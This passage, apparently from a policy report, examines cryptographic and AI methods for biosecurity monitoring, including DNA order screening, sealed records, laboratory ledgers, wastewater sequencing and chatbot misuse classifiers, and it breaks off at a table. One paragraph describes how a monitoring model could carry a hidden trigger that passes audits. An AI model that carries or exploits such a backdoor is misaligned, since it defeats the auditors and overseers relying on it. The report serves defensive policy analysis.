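Who holds the key is also a problem. In Fan and colleagues' system, the person who supplies the data holds the only key, so only that person can read the answer. In a monitoring system, that person would be the suspect, and investigators couldn't read the flag. If the investigators held the key instead, they could decrypt the data as well as the answer. Several independent bodies could each hold a share of the key and agree to decrypt only answers, but everyone would then have to trust that too few of them would collude to decrypt the data.

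Garfinkel's scheme avoids this problem by encrypting the classifier with the agency's key and leaving the data readable to the company. It would probably be slower than the systems in these tests, which leave the model's parameters unencrypted. Multiplying two encrypted numbers takes more work than multiplying an encrypted number by a readable one.

### Multiparty computation

Multiparty computation replaces the single key with two or more organisations that each hold part of the data. To hide the number 7, for example, the data's owner could give one server 61 and the other 46. The two shares add up to 107, and the last two digits give the hidden number, 7. Either share alone could belong to any number from 0 to 99. The servers can add hidden numbers without communicating, but to multiply them they have to exchange messages and use random numbers prepared in advance. They can then send their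 shares of the answer to an investigator, who learns the answer without getting a key to the data.

*FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B on 64 tokens in 10.6 seconds, using one GPU for each of the two parties. This is much faster than homomorphic encryption, even allowing for the shorter text. But each run also needed 160 gigabytes of single-use key material, which took another 6.6 seconds to generate. Ten million checks would require generating 1.6 billion gigabytes and delivering it to the servers.

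Distance between the two servers adds to the delay. They should belong to organisations that are unlikely to collude, so they may well be in different buildings or countries. For BERT-base, a far smaller language model, Ma and colleagues measured 1.1 seconds in their own setup but projected 9.9 seconds over a long-distance network.

The data stays secret as long as the two servers don't pool their shares and both follow the protocol. The design also assumes a trustworthy source for the key material. An agency and a civil liberties organisation might be plausible operators, but two departments of the same government would offer little protection because one minister could order them to cooperate. Ma and colleagues also point out that private computation could make abuse harder to detect, since it lets people use powerful models without revealing their questions to the company that runs them.

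### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave decrypts the data and runs the model normally, which avoids the heavy computation of the other two methods. *SpliTEE* (2026) compared ways of running two small language models, Llama-3B and Qwen-4B. Compared with an unprotected GPU, the models ran about 14 times slower when held entirely inside an enclave on an Intel processor, and about 13 times slower on an ordinary processor without an enclave. Most of the delay therefore came from not using a GPU, rather than from the enclave. Some newer GPUs have built-in enclaves, which remove this cause of delay.

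Other designs keep only part of the work in the enclave and send the rest to an ordinary GPU. *Towards Confidential and Efficient LLM Inference with Dual Privacy Protection* (2025) reports that such a design added 38% to the running time for Llama3-8B, compared with the same split without protection. *SpliTEE*'s design took at most 36 seconds to generate 800 tokens, compared with almost 83 seconds when the whole model ran in the enclave. But the GPU's operator receives a version of the data disguised by random changes, which make the original harder to recover. This protects the data less than keeping it in the enclave throughout, and the changes can make the model less accurate.

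The table compares the three methods. The tests used different models and measured different things, so the figures show only roughly what resources each method needs.

| | Homomorphic encryption | Multiparty computation | Secure enclave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model tested | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3B and Qwen-4B |
| Measured cost | 85.3 seconds on one GPU, or 21.6 on eight, to read 128 tokens | 10.6 seconds and 160 GB of one-time key material for 64 tokens | About 14 times slower than an unprotected GPU |
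| Who must be trusted | Whoever holds the decryption key, and the server to run the right computation | Two servers that don't collude and that follow the protocol, and the source of the key material | The chip's maker and whoever has physical access to the machine |
| Practical now | For short yes-or-no checks in small numbers | For short checks in moderate numbers | Yes, including for long documents |

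Only enclaves can currently run the kind of AI that Drexler describes, which reads widely and reasons through many steps. Enclaves are also the method with known physical attacks, and an attack on Drexler's design would be unusually rewarding because the enclave would hold readable data from many sources. SecureDNA's servers never receive readable orders, so someone who broke into one would find much less. If an agency used enclaves, it would make sense to house the machines in a building the agency didn't control.

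### Proving which model ran

An outsider also needs to know that the AI inside the boundary is the one the public was told about. For an enclave, remote attestation can provide evidence of this. The chip hashes the software loaded into the enclave and signs the hash with a key the manufacturer put in the chip. Anyone who knows the correct hash can then check that the expected program is running, and that program can check the model's parameters by hashing them too. If the program also signs each answer together with a hash of the input, an auditor can later confirm which data the model examined. These checks all depend on the chip being secure, and some attacks on enclaves have made a compromised machine appear genuine.

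A zero-knowledge proof of inference (running a trained model) can provide the same evidence without relying on special hardware. The model's owner first publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the parameters without revealing them. Each proof then shows that a particular answer came from running that model on an input that has its own published commitment. The person checking the proof learns neither the parameters nor the input.

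Checking that a model ran correctly can take little extra computing. *TensorCommitments* (2026) tested a method on LLaMA2-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters. For a 512-token run of about 10 seconds, preparing the evidence added 0.97% to the time and checking it added 0.12%. Hiding the input and parameters from the checker is a further requirement that generally takes far more computing.

Bluemke and colleagues suggest a public registry of models that have passed an audit. Users could then check cryptographically that an answer came from the audited version. In a monitoring system, this would prevent an agency from showing the auditor one classifier and running another. It wouldn't reduce the need for a good auditor, because the check shows only that the two classifiers are the same.

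These proofs don't show that the model classifies records correctly. A model that mistakes vaccine research for weapons work will make the same mistake every time, and each run will come with a valid proof. The proofs also don't show that the model looks only for biological threats. If someone trained it to flag members of an opposition party and label them as biological threats, the proofs would still be valid. An auditor might discover this by testing the model on many sample records, but a model that did this only when a record contained a rare name or phrase could pass the audit.

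The proof also doesn't show that the input is true or complete. People who know that an AI reads their records can leave things out or write misleading entries. An agency could feed the model false records about someone, then produce a valid proof that the approved model flagged that person.

### How many flags would be false?

A hypothetical system checks 10 million people once each. Ten of them are preparing a biological weapon. The system catches 90% of real threats and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

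It flags nine of the ten real threats. It also flags 0.1% of the 9,999,990 harmless people, or about 10,000. Investigators receive about 10,009 names, and only about one in 1,100 belongs to a real threat. With a false-alarm rate of one in a million, it would flag about 10 harmless people, so nearly half the names would belong to real threats.

| False-alarm rate | True flags | False flags | Chance that a flag is real |
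| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | About 10,000 | About 1 in 1,100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 9 | About 10 | About 1 in 2 |

In general, if p is the share of people who are real threats, d is the share of threats that the system catches and f is the false-alarm rate, then

chance that a flag is real = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

When threats are very rare, the result depends mostly on how the false-alarm rate, f, compares with p. Here p is one in a million, so f must be about that low for a typical flag to be worth taking seriously. Raising the catch rate from 90% to 100% would add only one true flag.

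Encryption doesn't change these numbers. It can hide the records of the roughly 9.99 million people whom the system doesn't flag, but investigators have to learn who the flagged people are and something about why the AI suspects them. Every false flag therefore exposes an innocent person. Most of these innocent people would be those whose legitimate work resembles weapons work, such as vaccine developers and scientists who study dangerous pathogens, and the system might flag the same people year after year.

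Reviewing the flags might be affordable. IFP estimates that a human check on a DNA customer costs $14.04, and at that rate 10,000 reviews would cost about $140,000. Investigating a suspected terrorist would cost far more. Even a cheap review also means that a stranger looks into someone's private life, and investigators who see a thousand false flags in a row might become careless and dismiss the real one.

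A false-alarm rate of one in a million is very hard to achieve. SecureDNA's latest test found about one random false alarm per 5,000 sequences, a rate that would produce 2,000 false alarms in 10 million checks. SecureDNA only looks for exact matches to a list, which is a much easier task than inferring people's intentions from their records, as an AI would have to do.

Even proving that a system had reached this rate would take a large test. To be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in a million, testers would need about 3 million harmless cases without a single false flag. They could probably collect enough harmless DNA orders for this. They couldn't measure the catch rate the same way, because that requires real examples, and no one is known to have used synthetic DNA in a biological weapon. Testers would have to invent examples, and real attackers might behave differently.

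A second check inside the sealed boundary could reduce the number of false flags that reach investigators. Suppose another AI reviews the first AI's 10,009 flags, with the same error rates but independent mistakes. Only about 10 of the false flags would remain, along with about eight of the nine true ones. The other 9,990 or so innocent people would never come to a human's attention. This is an advantage of Drexler's design, because a system without a sealed boundary would need people to do the second review.

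But the two AIs' mistakes probably wouldn't be independent. If one model mistook an unusual but legitimate project for a threat, the other could easily do the same, especially if both were trained on similar data. If the second AI wrongly confirmed even 10% of the false flags, 1,000 innocent people would still come under suspicion. The second AI wouldn't add much unless it used different evidence, such as a biosafety approval or a published grant.

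### Comparison with a warrant

In a warrant system, investigators must persuade a judge that they have reason to suspect someone before they search. Drexler's design searches everyone first and uses the results to identify suspects. It could therefore discover a plot that no one had reported, which a warrant system would miss.

A sealed AI could also reveal less about each person investigators examine. Police who search a laptop under a warrant may see family photographs and medical letters along with the evidence they came for. The AI could read the same files and report only whether they contained plans for a weapon. The limits on what investigators could ask would apply to all of them automatically, and the system could keep a record of each request. Garfinkel adds that a government could, after public discussion, set a numerical threshold of suspicion for a flag and require a higher one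 for less serious crimes.

The case for searching people whom nobody suspects is weaker. Garfinkel justifies such searches legally by comparing them to a sniffer dog's, but the comparison depends on a low enough false-alarm rate. In the hypothetical case above, more than 99.9% of flags would be wrong even at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The comparison is much more convincing at a rate of one in a million. It also covers only the first report, not the broader access that a flag might unlock.

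The design depends most on trust in the AI at the fifth step, where substantial evidence unlocks more data. If the AI decides what counts as substantial, a single mistake both casts suspicion on a person and removes the protection on their data. A judge could decide instead, but would need to know why the AI flagged the person. Drexler's AI can report a threat without revealing all the clues behind it. This protects bystanders whose data contributed to the finding, but it also makes the finding harder to challenge. When a police officer applies for a warrant, the judge can ask where the information came from, and the officer can be punished for lying. A judge who received only a name and a type of threat from the AI would have little to assess except the AI's past record, and there is hardly any record for biological weapons.

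The judge's approval would mean more if the judge could see the relevant clues in each flagged case. But one more person would then read the private data of everyone the AI wrongly flagged, and perhaps some data about the people around them. With ten false flags a year, a serious check on the AI might justify this loss of privacy. With 10,000, a court would have to review about 27 cases every day, nearly all of them about innocent people, and might soon approve them without much thought.

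## Can orders be linked across companies without tracking every customer?

A DNA synthesis provider that sees only its own orders may miss a pattern visible across several providers. Finding that pattern would require linking orders from different companies, which is the hardest privacy problem in synthesis screening. There are two main cryptographic proposals. One, SecureDNA's log, records only matches with the hazard list, but it can't distinguish between customers. The other keeps sealed records of every order, which investigators could open only after an attack.

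### Why linking needs a memory

A system that checks orders one at a time can delete each query after answering it, because whether the graduate student's fluorescent protein gene is on the hazard list doesn't depend on what anyone ordered last month. To link orders, a system has to store earlier ones for as long as a pattern might take to form. It also has to identify which orders belong together, and the obvious way is to record who placed them. Even if every sequence in that record stayed secret, it would show which companies a laboratory buys from and how often.

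The industry consortium's protocol encourages member providers to warn each other about problematic orders or customers, but they rarely do, according to Rose, Alexanian and colleagues (2024) in *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis*. They compare spotting such orders to spotting money laundering, which can look innocent to any one bank.

Matching customers is also technically difficult. EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025) recommends that providers collect at least a name, affiliation, address, phone number and email. Providers can compare these details privately using a keyed hash, but it only matches identical entries, so two spellings of one university would look like two customers. Research groups often share a purchasing account. Some experts have suggested giving each user a personal number, as with drug prescriptions,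 but according to Rose and colleagues, no authority exists to issue one.

IFP proposes a credential that a researcher would earn once and then use with every provider, avoiding repeated checks. IFP says the credential could also reveal suspicious activity across companies, which it would do by joining a researcher's separate purchase histories into one. A less intrusive version could turn the credential into a keyed hash and add that hash to a shared log only when an order matched the hazard list. A student whose orders never matched would not appear in the log. A scientist who regularly orders DNA from regulated viruses would appear often, but the log's operator couldn't turn the hash into a name without help from the keyholders.

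### SecureDNA's log of matches

SecureDNA's designers chose not to track customers. One of their stated aims is to track pieces of controlled sequences across all providers and benchtop synthesizers while protecting legitimate customers' privacy. In the system Baum and colleagues describe, the database logs which entries on the hashed hazard list have matched an order and which provider sent the order. Harmless orders are not logged. If matches accumulate suspiciously, the system can alert the providers or law enforcement. Providers can then pause orders in progress and require proof of authorization for related requests.

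The weakness of this design is that the log doesn't show whether a cluster of matches came from one customer or from several laboratories studying the same virus after an outbreak. Baum and colleagues expect about 50 legitimate requests for controlled sequences a day worldwide. Over 90 days, the log would collect about 4,500 legitimate orders, and common research subjects would soon have matches from many places. The log also counts orders placed with exemption tokens. Providers would have to look up the customers behind each suspicious cluster, so a false alarm would expose several innocent laboratories at once. The log protects benchtop users less well, because a machine's own certificate may identify a single laboratory.

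Linking also depends more heavily on wide adoption than ordinary screening does, because the system can link two orders only if it receives both. If customers chose providers at random, a system covering half of all orders would receive both in only 25% of cases, and one covering 80% would receive both in 64%. Baum and colleagues accept that detection requires most providers to take part. They doubt that governments would share national logs with each other, and argue that a free service from a nonprofit in a neutral country has a better chance. That is plausible, but governments would still have to trust a single Swiss foundation with the log.

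The main alternative is a government or industry body. ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), addressed to the White House science office, suggests that US agencies either create a federal database or encourage a platform for sharing reports. A database of readable orders would make linking much easier, because analysts could compare names and sequences directly. But it would give one government the research plans of every customer whose provider took part, and foreign providers would have little reason to join. IFP says the problem is as much about coordination as technology, and reports that early work on an industry-wide clearinghouse has begun.

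### Sealed records for use after an attack

In January 2024, the protein designer David Baker and the geneticist George Church called for providers to screen and log all synthesized DNA. Investigators could decrypt the records if a new biological threat appeared, according to the Institute for Protein Design's *David Baker and George Church call for enhanced controls on DNA synthesis* (2024). In *Protein design meets biosecurity*, Baker and Church (2024) argued that better security "need not threaten information sharing".

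Baum and colleagues suggest a way to do this with SecureDNA. The system would store hashed records of orders, divide each old key among several trusted authorities, and release the keys only after a catastrophe. They give only this outline, but the steps follow from how the system already works:

1. The database keeps the keyed hashes from each order, along with the date and the provider's account.
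2. When the keyservers change their key, each authority receives a share of the old one.
3. After a catastrophe, an agreed number of authorities combine their shares and restore the key.
4. Investigators use it to hash pieces of the agent's genome, then look for the same codes in the records.
5. A match leads them to a provider, whose own files name the customer.

In the earlier example with small numbers, a piece of DNA hashed to 4, and the secret key 3 turned this into 18. If the next key is 7, the same piece becomes 4^7 = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 23. The records contain an 18 from the first period and an 8 from the second, and nobody without the keys can tell that they stand for the same DNA. Investigators who found that piece in a pathogen would need the key from each period to find that period's order.

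Storage is not a serious obstacle. SecureDNA's current servers can screen more than 4 trillion bases a year, which Baum and colleagues expect to meet global demand through 2029. At one 32-byte hash per base, a year's records at that volume would fill about 128 terabytes. The system checks several kinds of sequence fragment, so the total might be a few times larger.

However, keeping the old keys creates a privacy risk. Once authorities released a key, anyone with it and the records could test any published genome against every order from that period, including those of companies with no connection to the attack.

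The authorities could avoid most of this by never rebuilding the key. Each could apply its own share to the pieces that investigators submit, as the keyservers do during screening. Investigators would then get only the hashes for the pathogen's DNA. In the small example, they would receive the 18 without learning the 3. The authorities could also destroy their shares after a fixed period, such as ten years, which would permanently seal the older records.

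Even so, the records would have to stay secret for years, while methods of attack improve. Someone could copy them today and decrypt them later if a quantum computer large enough to recover SecureDNA's keys is built. Splitting the key among more authorities wouldn't help, because the attacker wouldn't need their shares.

The table compares these proposals with the ordinary business records that a June 2026 open letter asked the US Congress to require. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, helped organise the letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*.

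| | What it stores | For how long | Who can read it | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SecureDNA's log | Matches with the hazard list, by provider | No period set | The database operator, who sees hashed entries | Described as part of the system, but with no published results for linking |
| Baker and Church's log | All synthesized sequences, encrypted | Left open | Investigators, after a new threat appears | Proposed |
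| Split-key records | Keyed hashes of orders | No period set | Several authorities together, after a catastrophe | Proposed |
| Records in the FAI letter | Orders and sequence data | No period set | The provider, and investigators with a legitimate need | Many large providers already keep them |

The letter's signatories include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several DNA synthesis companies, as well as Baker and SecureDNA's Kevin Esvelt. Martin Hellman also signed it. The Diffie-Hellman assumption behind SecureDNA's keyed hash is partly named after him. The letter's requests nevertheless don't include encrypting the records.

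### Detection or attribution?

Finding a plot before an attack is better than tracing it afterwards, since it could save the victims. But detection requires continuous monitoring, produces false alarms, and works only for hazards that the system recognises. Sealed records reveal nothing until someone opens them, and they don't depend on a hazard list, because investigators can work out what to look for from the pathogen itself. They could therefore help trace an AI-designed agent that every screening tool had missed.

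Attribution would work best for agents of this unfamiliar kind, because a distinctive artificial sequence might appear in only one or two orders. A search for a well-known virus would turn up every laboratory that had ordered its genes for vaccines or tests. Mutation during an outbreak would be less of a problem. A genome of 30,000 bases contains 29,971 overlapping pieces of 30 bases, and ten single-base changes would alter at most 300 of them, so 99% would still match.

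A match would be a lead rather than proof. Rose and colleagues point out that researchers commonly pass genetic material to each other without a formal agreement, so the person who ordered the DNA may not be the person who misused it. Investigators also could be unable to identify the customer if the provider had deleted its files. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that states can make their own DNA, so commercial records might contain no trace of a government programme.

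Supporters of record-keeping also hope it would prevent attacks. According to the FAI letter, "Awareness of traceability itself deters misuse." IFP compares record-keeping to LoJack, a hidden transmitter that lets police track stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in American cities that adopted LoJack, even though fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves couldn't tell which cars were protected.

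The comparison supports the idea that uncertainty can deter, but car thieves steal repeatedly, want to keep the proceeds and hope to stay out of prison. Someone willing to start a pandemic may not expect to survive it, or may want the credit. LoJack also helps police while the crime is in progress, whereas sealed records help only after the harm is done. With no past attacks of this kind to study, nobody can measure how many attackers the records would deter.

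Traceability might have a larger effect on companies. IFP suggests that many providers don't screen partly because, without good records, it is hard to trace misused DNA to its manufacturer. A provider that expected investigators to identify it would have more reason to check its customers. But it would also have a reason to avoid keeping records, so traceability would have this effect only if the law required record-keeping.

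### Objections and replies

Providers worry about handing over sensitive customer information, including trade secrets. Rose and colleagues, who include employees of SecureDNA and the DNA provider Twist Bioscience, reply that companies could share warnings without revealing sequences, for example through homomorphic encryption. They propose this for the future, but encrypting sequences wouldn't hide who a company's customers are or how much they buy, which the company may also want to keep private. SecureDNA's log comes closer to meeting this concern because it contains no customer names or harmless orders.

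The main privacy objection to a universal record is that almost everyone in it would be innocent. Judging by SecureDNA's own test, a log of only the matches would leave out more than 99% of what people order. Supporters can reply that many large providers already keep readable records of their orders, and that sealed records would be safer. This is a good argument for sealing the existing files but a weaker one for adding a central copy, because the providers would still have the readable originals and investigators would still need them to identify a customer.

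Critics can also object that "catastrophe" has no technical definition, so the keyholders would have to decide what qualifies. A thousand deaths from an engineered virus surely would, but a suspicious outbreak with three deaths might not, and officials would want the records most urgently while the cause was still uncertain. If the keyholders were independent bodies in different countries, no government could open the records alone, but one keyholder that refused to cooperate might delay an investigation while people were dying. Requiring three of five keyholders instead of all five would reduce that risk but make it easier for a few of them to open the records without good cause.

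## Could laboratories, sewage and chatbot use be monitored under the same limits?

The same limits would work for only some of this data. Cryptography suits DNA orders because a computer can compare a short sequence with a list. Sewage programmes also look for listed pathogens, but laboratories and chatbot companies have no comparable list. Their monitoring therefore relies on judgement, and someone usually has to be able to read the data. Most technical limits in use today are filters, access rules and deletion dates, which depend on the organisation that holds the data.

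### Laboratory records

Many laboratories now use software that logs their stocks of biological material, reagent use, sequencing runs, equipment status and when staff enter restricted rooms. Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026) write in *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), that inspectors have to reconcile such records by hand across different systems and formats. Inspectors also visit only periodically, and during the COVID-19 pandemic several national regulators postponed many inspections.

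AI could learn a laboratory's normal pattern and flag departures from it, such as unusually frequent withdrawals of a sample or reagent use that doesn't fit an approved protocol. A person would examine the flagged records. Drug manufacturers already use similar software to spot faults. Vendors of laboratory software also advertise AI features. Smith and colleagues treat these advertisements only as a sign of where the market is heading, because public sources don't systematically document what laboratories have installed.

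Staff and their employer have the most to lose from laboratory monitoring. Entry logs show who works late and with whom, and reagent records can reveal a project long before publication. Unusual activity also has many innocent causes, such as a deadline or a new student.

Smith and colleagues also discuss distributed ledgers, which are shared records that nobody can alter without leaving evidence. The laboratory would keep its files and post to the ledger only a hash of each important record, with the time, the quantity of material, and an identifier for the person responsible. An inspector could then use the hash to confirm that a transfer record was made on the day of the transfer, not in the week before the inspection.

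A ledger of this kind protects the accuracy of records more than their privacy. Everyone with access can see who moved how much material and when, and Smith and colleagues warn that such details can be sensitive even when the files stay elsewhere. The hashes could also leak information, because a log entry that contains only a date, a name and a quantity is easy to guess, like a short piece of DNA. The laboratory would have to add a secret random number to each entry before hashing it. The ledger also cannot correct an entry that was false when it was recorded.

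Organisations also have to join. The shipping company Maersk and IBM closed TradeLens, a ledger for global trade, because too few companies took part to make it viable.

Stocktaking is one laboratory check with an exact rule. If a laboratory starts the year with 40 vials, receives 5, uses 12 and destroys 3, it should have 30 left. In principle, the laboratory could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its records balance without revealing these numbers. The proof might expose a missing vial, but not the misuse of one that staff had logged as used.

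Weapons work is much harder to detect than a bookkeeping error because peaceful and prohibited research often look the same. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification body and no agreed procedure for assessing or contesting an AI's findings. In September 2025, President Trump promised to lead an effort to enforce the treaty with an AI verification system. Six months later, Smith and colleagues wrote that the idea had not progressed beyond exploratory discussion within the treaty's framework.

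### Laboratories run by AI agents

An automated laboratory is easier to monitor in one respect, because its machines need written instructions. AutoDNA, a system at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, uses AI agents to turn requests in ordinary language into molecular biology experiments and operate the instruments. Before running the instruments, it tests their code in a simulation. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, points out that this test can catch an attempt to take a measurement before loading the sample, but that screening for misuse needs a separate assessment of the proposed work.

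The system prompted a debate in November 2026, in which the synthetic biologist Julius Lucks questioned whether it had enough human oversight. Haibo Chen, one of its developers, replied that such a laboratory would need its own biosecurity plan, with explicit human authorization and a way to pause experiments in progress. In a commentary on the work, James Zou called for experiments to be screened before they run. Turner also says laboratories should control access and record who authorized what.

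The immediate danger is easy to overstate. People built AutoDNA, prepared its reagents and dealt with some equipment failures. Its demonstrations involved only DNA and RNA, not living cells. *AI Scientist Agents and Biosecurity* argues that AI agents are getting better at planning but still struggle with hands-on laboratory work and open-ended troubleshooting. But Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 has already run 36,000 experiments through a robotic laboratory and cut the cost of making a target protein by 40%.

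A laboratory could check each experimental plan the way a DNA provider checks an order, but the plan would reveal much more than a sequence does, including the purpose and method of the research. There is also no list of hazardous experiments to compare it with. Turner wants tests of whether screening correctly classifies risky experiments, but the testers would first have to agree on which experiments a system should stop.

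### Sewage and air

Most sewage monitoring uses PCR, a test that finds only the pathogens its designers chose. Grimm explains in *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics* that metagenomic sequencing instead breaks all the DNA and RNA in a sample into short fragments and reads them. This method can find a virus nobody was looking for, but it also reads everything else in the sample. SecureBio's *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses* reports that human viruses make up roughly one in 10,000 sequences from CASPER, a US sewage-monitoring network. Most of the rest come from bacteria, and some come from people.

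*Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) reports that the CASPER wastewater network collected 1,206 samples from 27 sites in nine states between December 2023 and December 2025. The sites serve 13 million people, and each sample yielded about a billion read pairs (two readings from one fragment). Lungfish's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes weekly sampling by one of the network's partners at 30 sites in 11 states. The company Biobot monitored 14 sites, representing about 14 million people, during the 2026 World Cup.

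Results still take days. SecureBio (2026), a nonprofit that helps run CASPER, reported a record of seven days from collecting a sample to warning local health officials about measles. It sees a way to cut this to five days, and eventually to three with heavy investment. A proposed federal programme, Biothreat Radar, aims for 24 hours, according to the Center for Health Security's *Why Metagenomic Surveillance Requires Investment in Decision-making Support, Not Just Technology* (2026). *A National Viral Radar for a Global Mass Gathering* (Matus and Harrison, 2026) gives Biobot's average time to report a worrying detection as under 12 hours, but this is not measured from when the sample was taken.

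AI mainly helps clear the backlog of flagged sequences. SecureBio's software flags only a small fraction of sequences, but even these had threatened to overwhelm its expert reviewers. SecureBio now gives them to leading AI models, along with a database search tool and written criteria. The models handle the clear cases, which has cut the human workload by about 80%. Pandora Report's *25 Years After 9/11* (2026) also describes a 2026 offer by the US Department of Homeland Security of up to $999,990 in prizes for AI that identifies biological threats in environmental data.

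### Human DNA in the samples

The human DNA in a single person's stool can be enough to identify them. *Reconstruction of the personal information from human genome reads* (2023) tested samples from 343 people in Japan whose genetic records the researchers already had. The method matched samples to the right person's record with 93.3% sensitivity and predicted ancestry for 98.3% of the samples. The researchers also sequenced five samples much more deeply and recovered some medically important variants. *Inadvertent human genomic bycatch and intentional capture raise beneficial applications* (2023) found that air, water and ground samples can also contain human DNA.

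City sewage mixes DNA from thousands or millions of people, so tracing a fragment to one person should be far harder. The stool study doesn't measure how much harder, and this protection weakens as fewer people contribute to the sewage. In *Operational criteria for the ethical justification of wastewater surveillance*, Sun, Pang and colleagues (2026) are most concerned about places such as aircraft, dormitories and office buildings.

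Laboratories usually remove human DNA by comparing each fragment with reference human genomes and discarding the matches. Seidel, Kaipf and colleagues (2025), in *nf-core/detaxizer*, tested several filters on an artificial mixture of about 10 million human read pairs and 21 million microbial ones. The best single pipeline missed 3,770 human pairs, or 0.04%, and the worst missed 69,725. If 1% of a CASPER sample's billion read pairs were human, the best pipeline's miss rate would leave nearly 4,000 of them. Results for sewage could differ, since the test used DNA from only three people and nine kinds of microbe.

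Stricter filtering also makes a surveillance system less useful. The filter could not classify 98% of the human pairs that the best pipeline missed. Discarding all unclassified pairs would remove nearly all of these, but also another 225,559 microbial pairs. Some unclassified pairs could come from a new pathogen, so a programme looking for unknown threats has a strong reason to keep them.

A filter also works less well for people whose DNA differs from its reference genomes. Guccione, Patel and colleagues (2025) found in *Incomplete human reference genomes can drive false sex biases* that an older reference with an incomplete Y chromosome let male DNA through, and software then misclassified some of it as microbial. Filtering with a more diverse set of genomes prevented re-identification in samples from people with matching genetic records. This is encouraging because individual samples like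 these should be easier to trace than pooled sewage.

Filters meant to remove human DNA have failed in practice. *Re-analysis of metagenomic sequences from acute flaccid myelitis patients* (2015) examined 43 public files that were supposed to contain no human DNA, and found between 18,215 and more than 6 million human reads in each. *Human mitochondrial DNA in public metagenomes* (2025) reports that current methods often fail to remove mitochondrial DNA, a small separate part of the human genome. rebuilding.tech's *Accelerating the Defensive Deployment of Pathogen Sequencing* proposes that the US health department issue guidance on removing human DNA before uploading data. Even a perfect filter would protect only the released data, because the laboratory has to read the human DNA before it can remove it.

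### What the pathogens reveal

Pathogen sequences alone can expose people and organisations. CASPER detected a single measles case among more than a million people. In another sample, from downstream of an international airport, it found a mumps vaccine strain that isn't used in the United States. SecureBio inferred that someone had been vaccinated shortly before flying in. Either finding could help single out a person when combined with hospital or travel records, although neither includes a name.

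Sewage can also reveal what a laboratory is working on. Biobot found rubella at one site, with a sequence that matched a vaccine or laboratory strain. An online search found a local facility that makes rubella products, and Matus and Harrison concluded that a research facility was the most likely source. SecureBio's detection team, formerly called the Nucleic Acid Observatory, traced an engineered virus to harmless vaccine development at one of its sites. A weapons monitor should be able to make such discoveries, but in these two cases they exposed the work of legitimate laboratories.

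Programmes can reduce the harm by limiting what they publish. *Statewide multi-year wastewater sequencing reveals dual origins of HIV-1 signal* removed human sequences and withheld the names of cities to avoid stigmatising them. Sun and colleagues recommend reporting results for the largest practical area, deleting data early and using differential privacy, but say these safeguards still need testing. They also want authorities to be willing to forgo sewage monitoring where its benefits don't justify the intrusion. One programme at a student residence paused sewage testing after finding that the weekly results lagged behind those of compulsory saliva tests.

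### Chatbots

Conversations with a chatbot can reveal more about a person's intentions than laboratory records or sewage, and AI companies usually process them in readable form. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (June 2025), OpenAI described monitors that run on all its products with advanced models. If an exchange about biology looks unsafe, the system blocks the answer and starts an automated review, and employees read the exchange when needed. OpenAI may suspend the account and, in egregious cases, notify the police.

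The company's *ChatGPT agent System Card*, published a month later, described two stages of checking. A fast classifier detects whether an exchange concerns biology. If it does, a slower reasoning model classifies it within a taxonomy of biological threats. A virologist's ordinary questions will therefore often go through both stages, while a conversation about cooking should go through only the first.

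Anthropic trains its classifiers on AI-generated examples of permitted and forbidden content, based on rules written in ordinary language. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reported that the classifiers made the company's model refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic. In January 2026, Anthropic reported a refusal rate of 0.05% for a later version. At that rate, a service handling 100 million requests a day would refuse 50,000 of them. Anthropic's 2025 retention rules allowed it to keep conversations flagged as violations for up to two years and their classifier scores for up to seven.

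The threshold for telling the police is less precise than the classifiers' scores. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) says that a small trained team reviews conversations in which users appear to be planning to harm others. The team may refer a case to the police if it finds an imminent threat of serious physical harm. The word "imminent" fits a threat to attack someone tonight better than a biological project that could take months. For biological cases, OpenAI uses the word "egregious", which leaves even more to the reviewers' judgement.

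Companies have also published ways to study chatbot use without employees reading conversations. Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues introduced in 2024, has an AI model summarise each conversation, groups similar summaries, and writes a description of each group without private details. It drops groups that are too small and uses AI again to check for remaining personal information. Analysts can see, for example, that many people ask for help with coding, without seeing who asked or what they wrote.

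Clio's privacy protection depends on instructions to an AI and limits on staff access. It has no mathematical guarantee, and Anthropic's computers still process conversations as readable text. Anthropic also used Clio to find a network of accounts producing search-engine spam, which it then removed. It could do this only because it could trace a group of conversations back to the accounts. Google researchers later proposed Urania (2025), a similar system with differential privacy. This gives a firmer guarantee but suits only the study of overall trends.

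### Biological design tools

Developers can't monitor design tools that run on a user's own computer, but they can limit the tools' capabilities without collecting information about users. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on DNA, left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. According to Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace*, the model then performed poorly on proteins from those viruses.

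Chatbots that write software make the boundary less clear, because they can help people use, modify or build design tools. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* recommends that misuse detection cover this work, but says that telling harmful coding from legitimate coding will probably take more research. The same few lines of code might be used in a vaccine project or a weapon, and the user might never tell the chatbot which.

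### What counts as a match?

The table compares the three sources with DNA orders. The second column matters most for a cryptographic limit, because a computer can enforce a rule only if someone can state it exactly.

| Source | What triggers a flag | Who can read harmless data | Technical limits in use | Limits only proposed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
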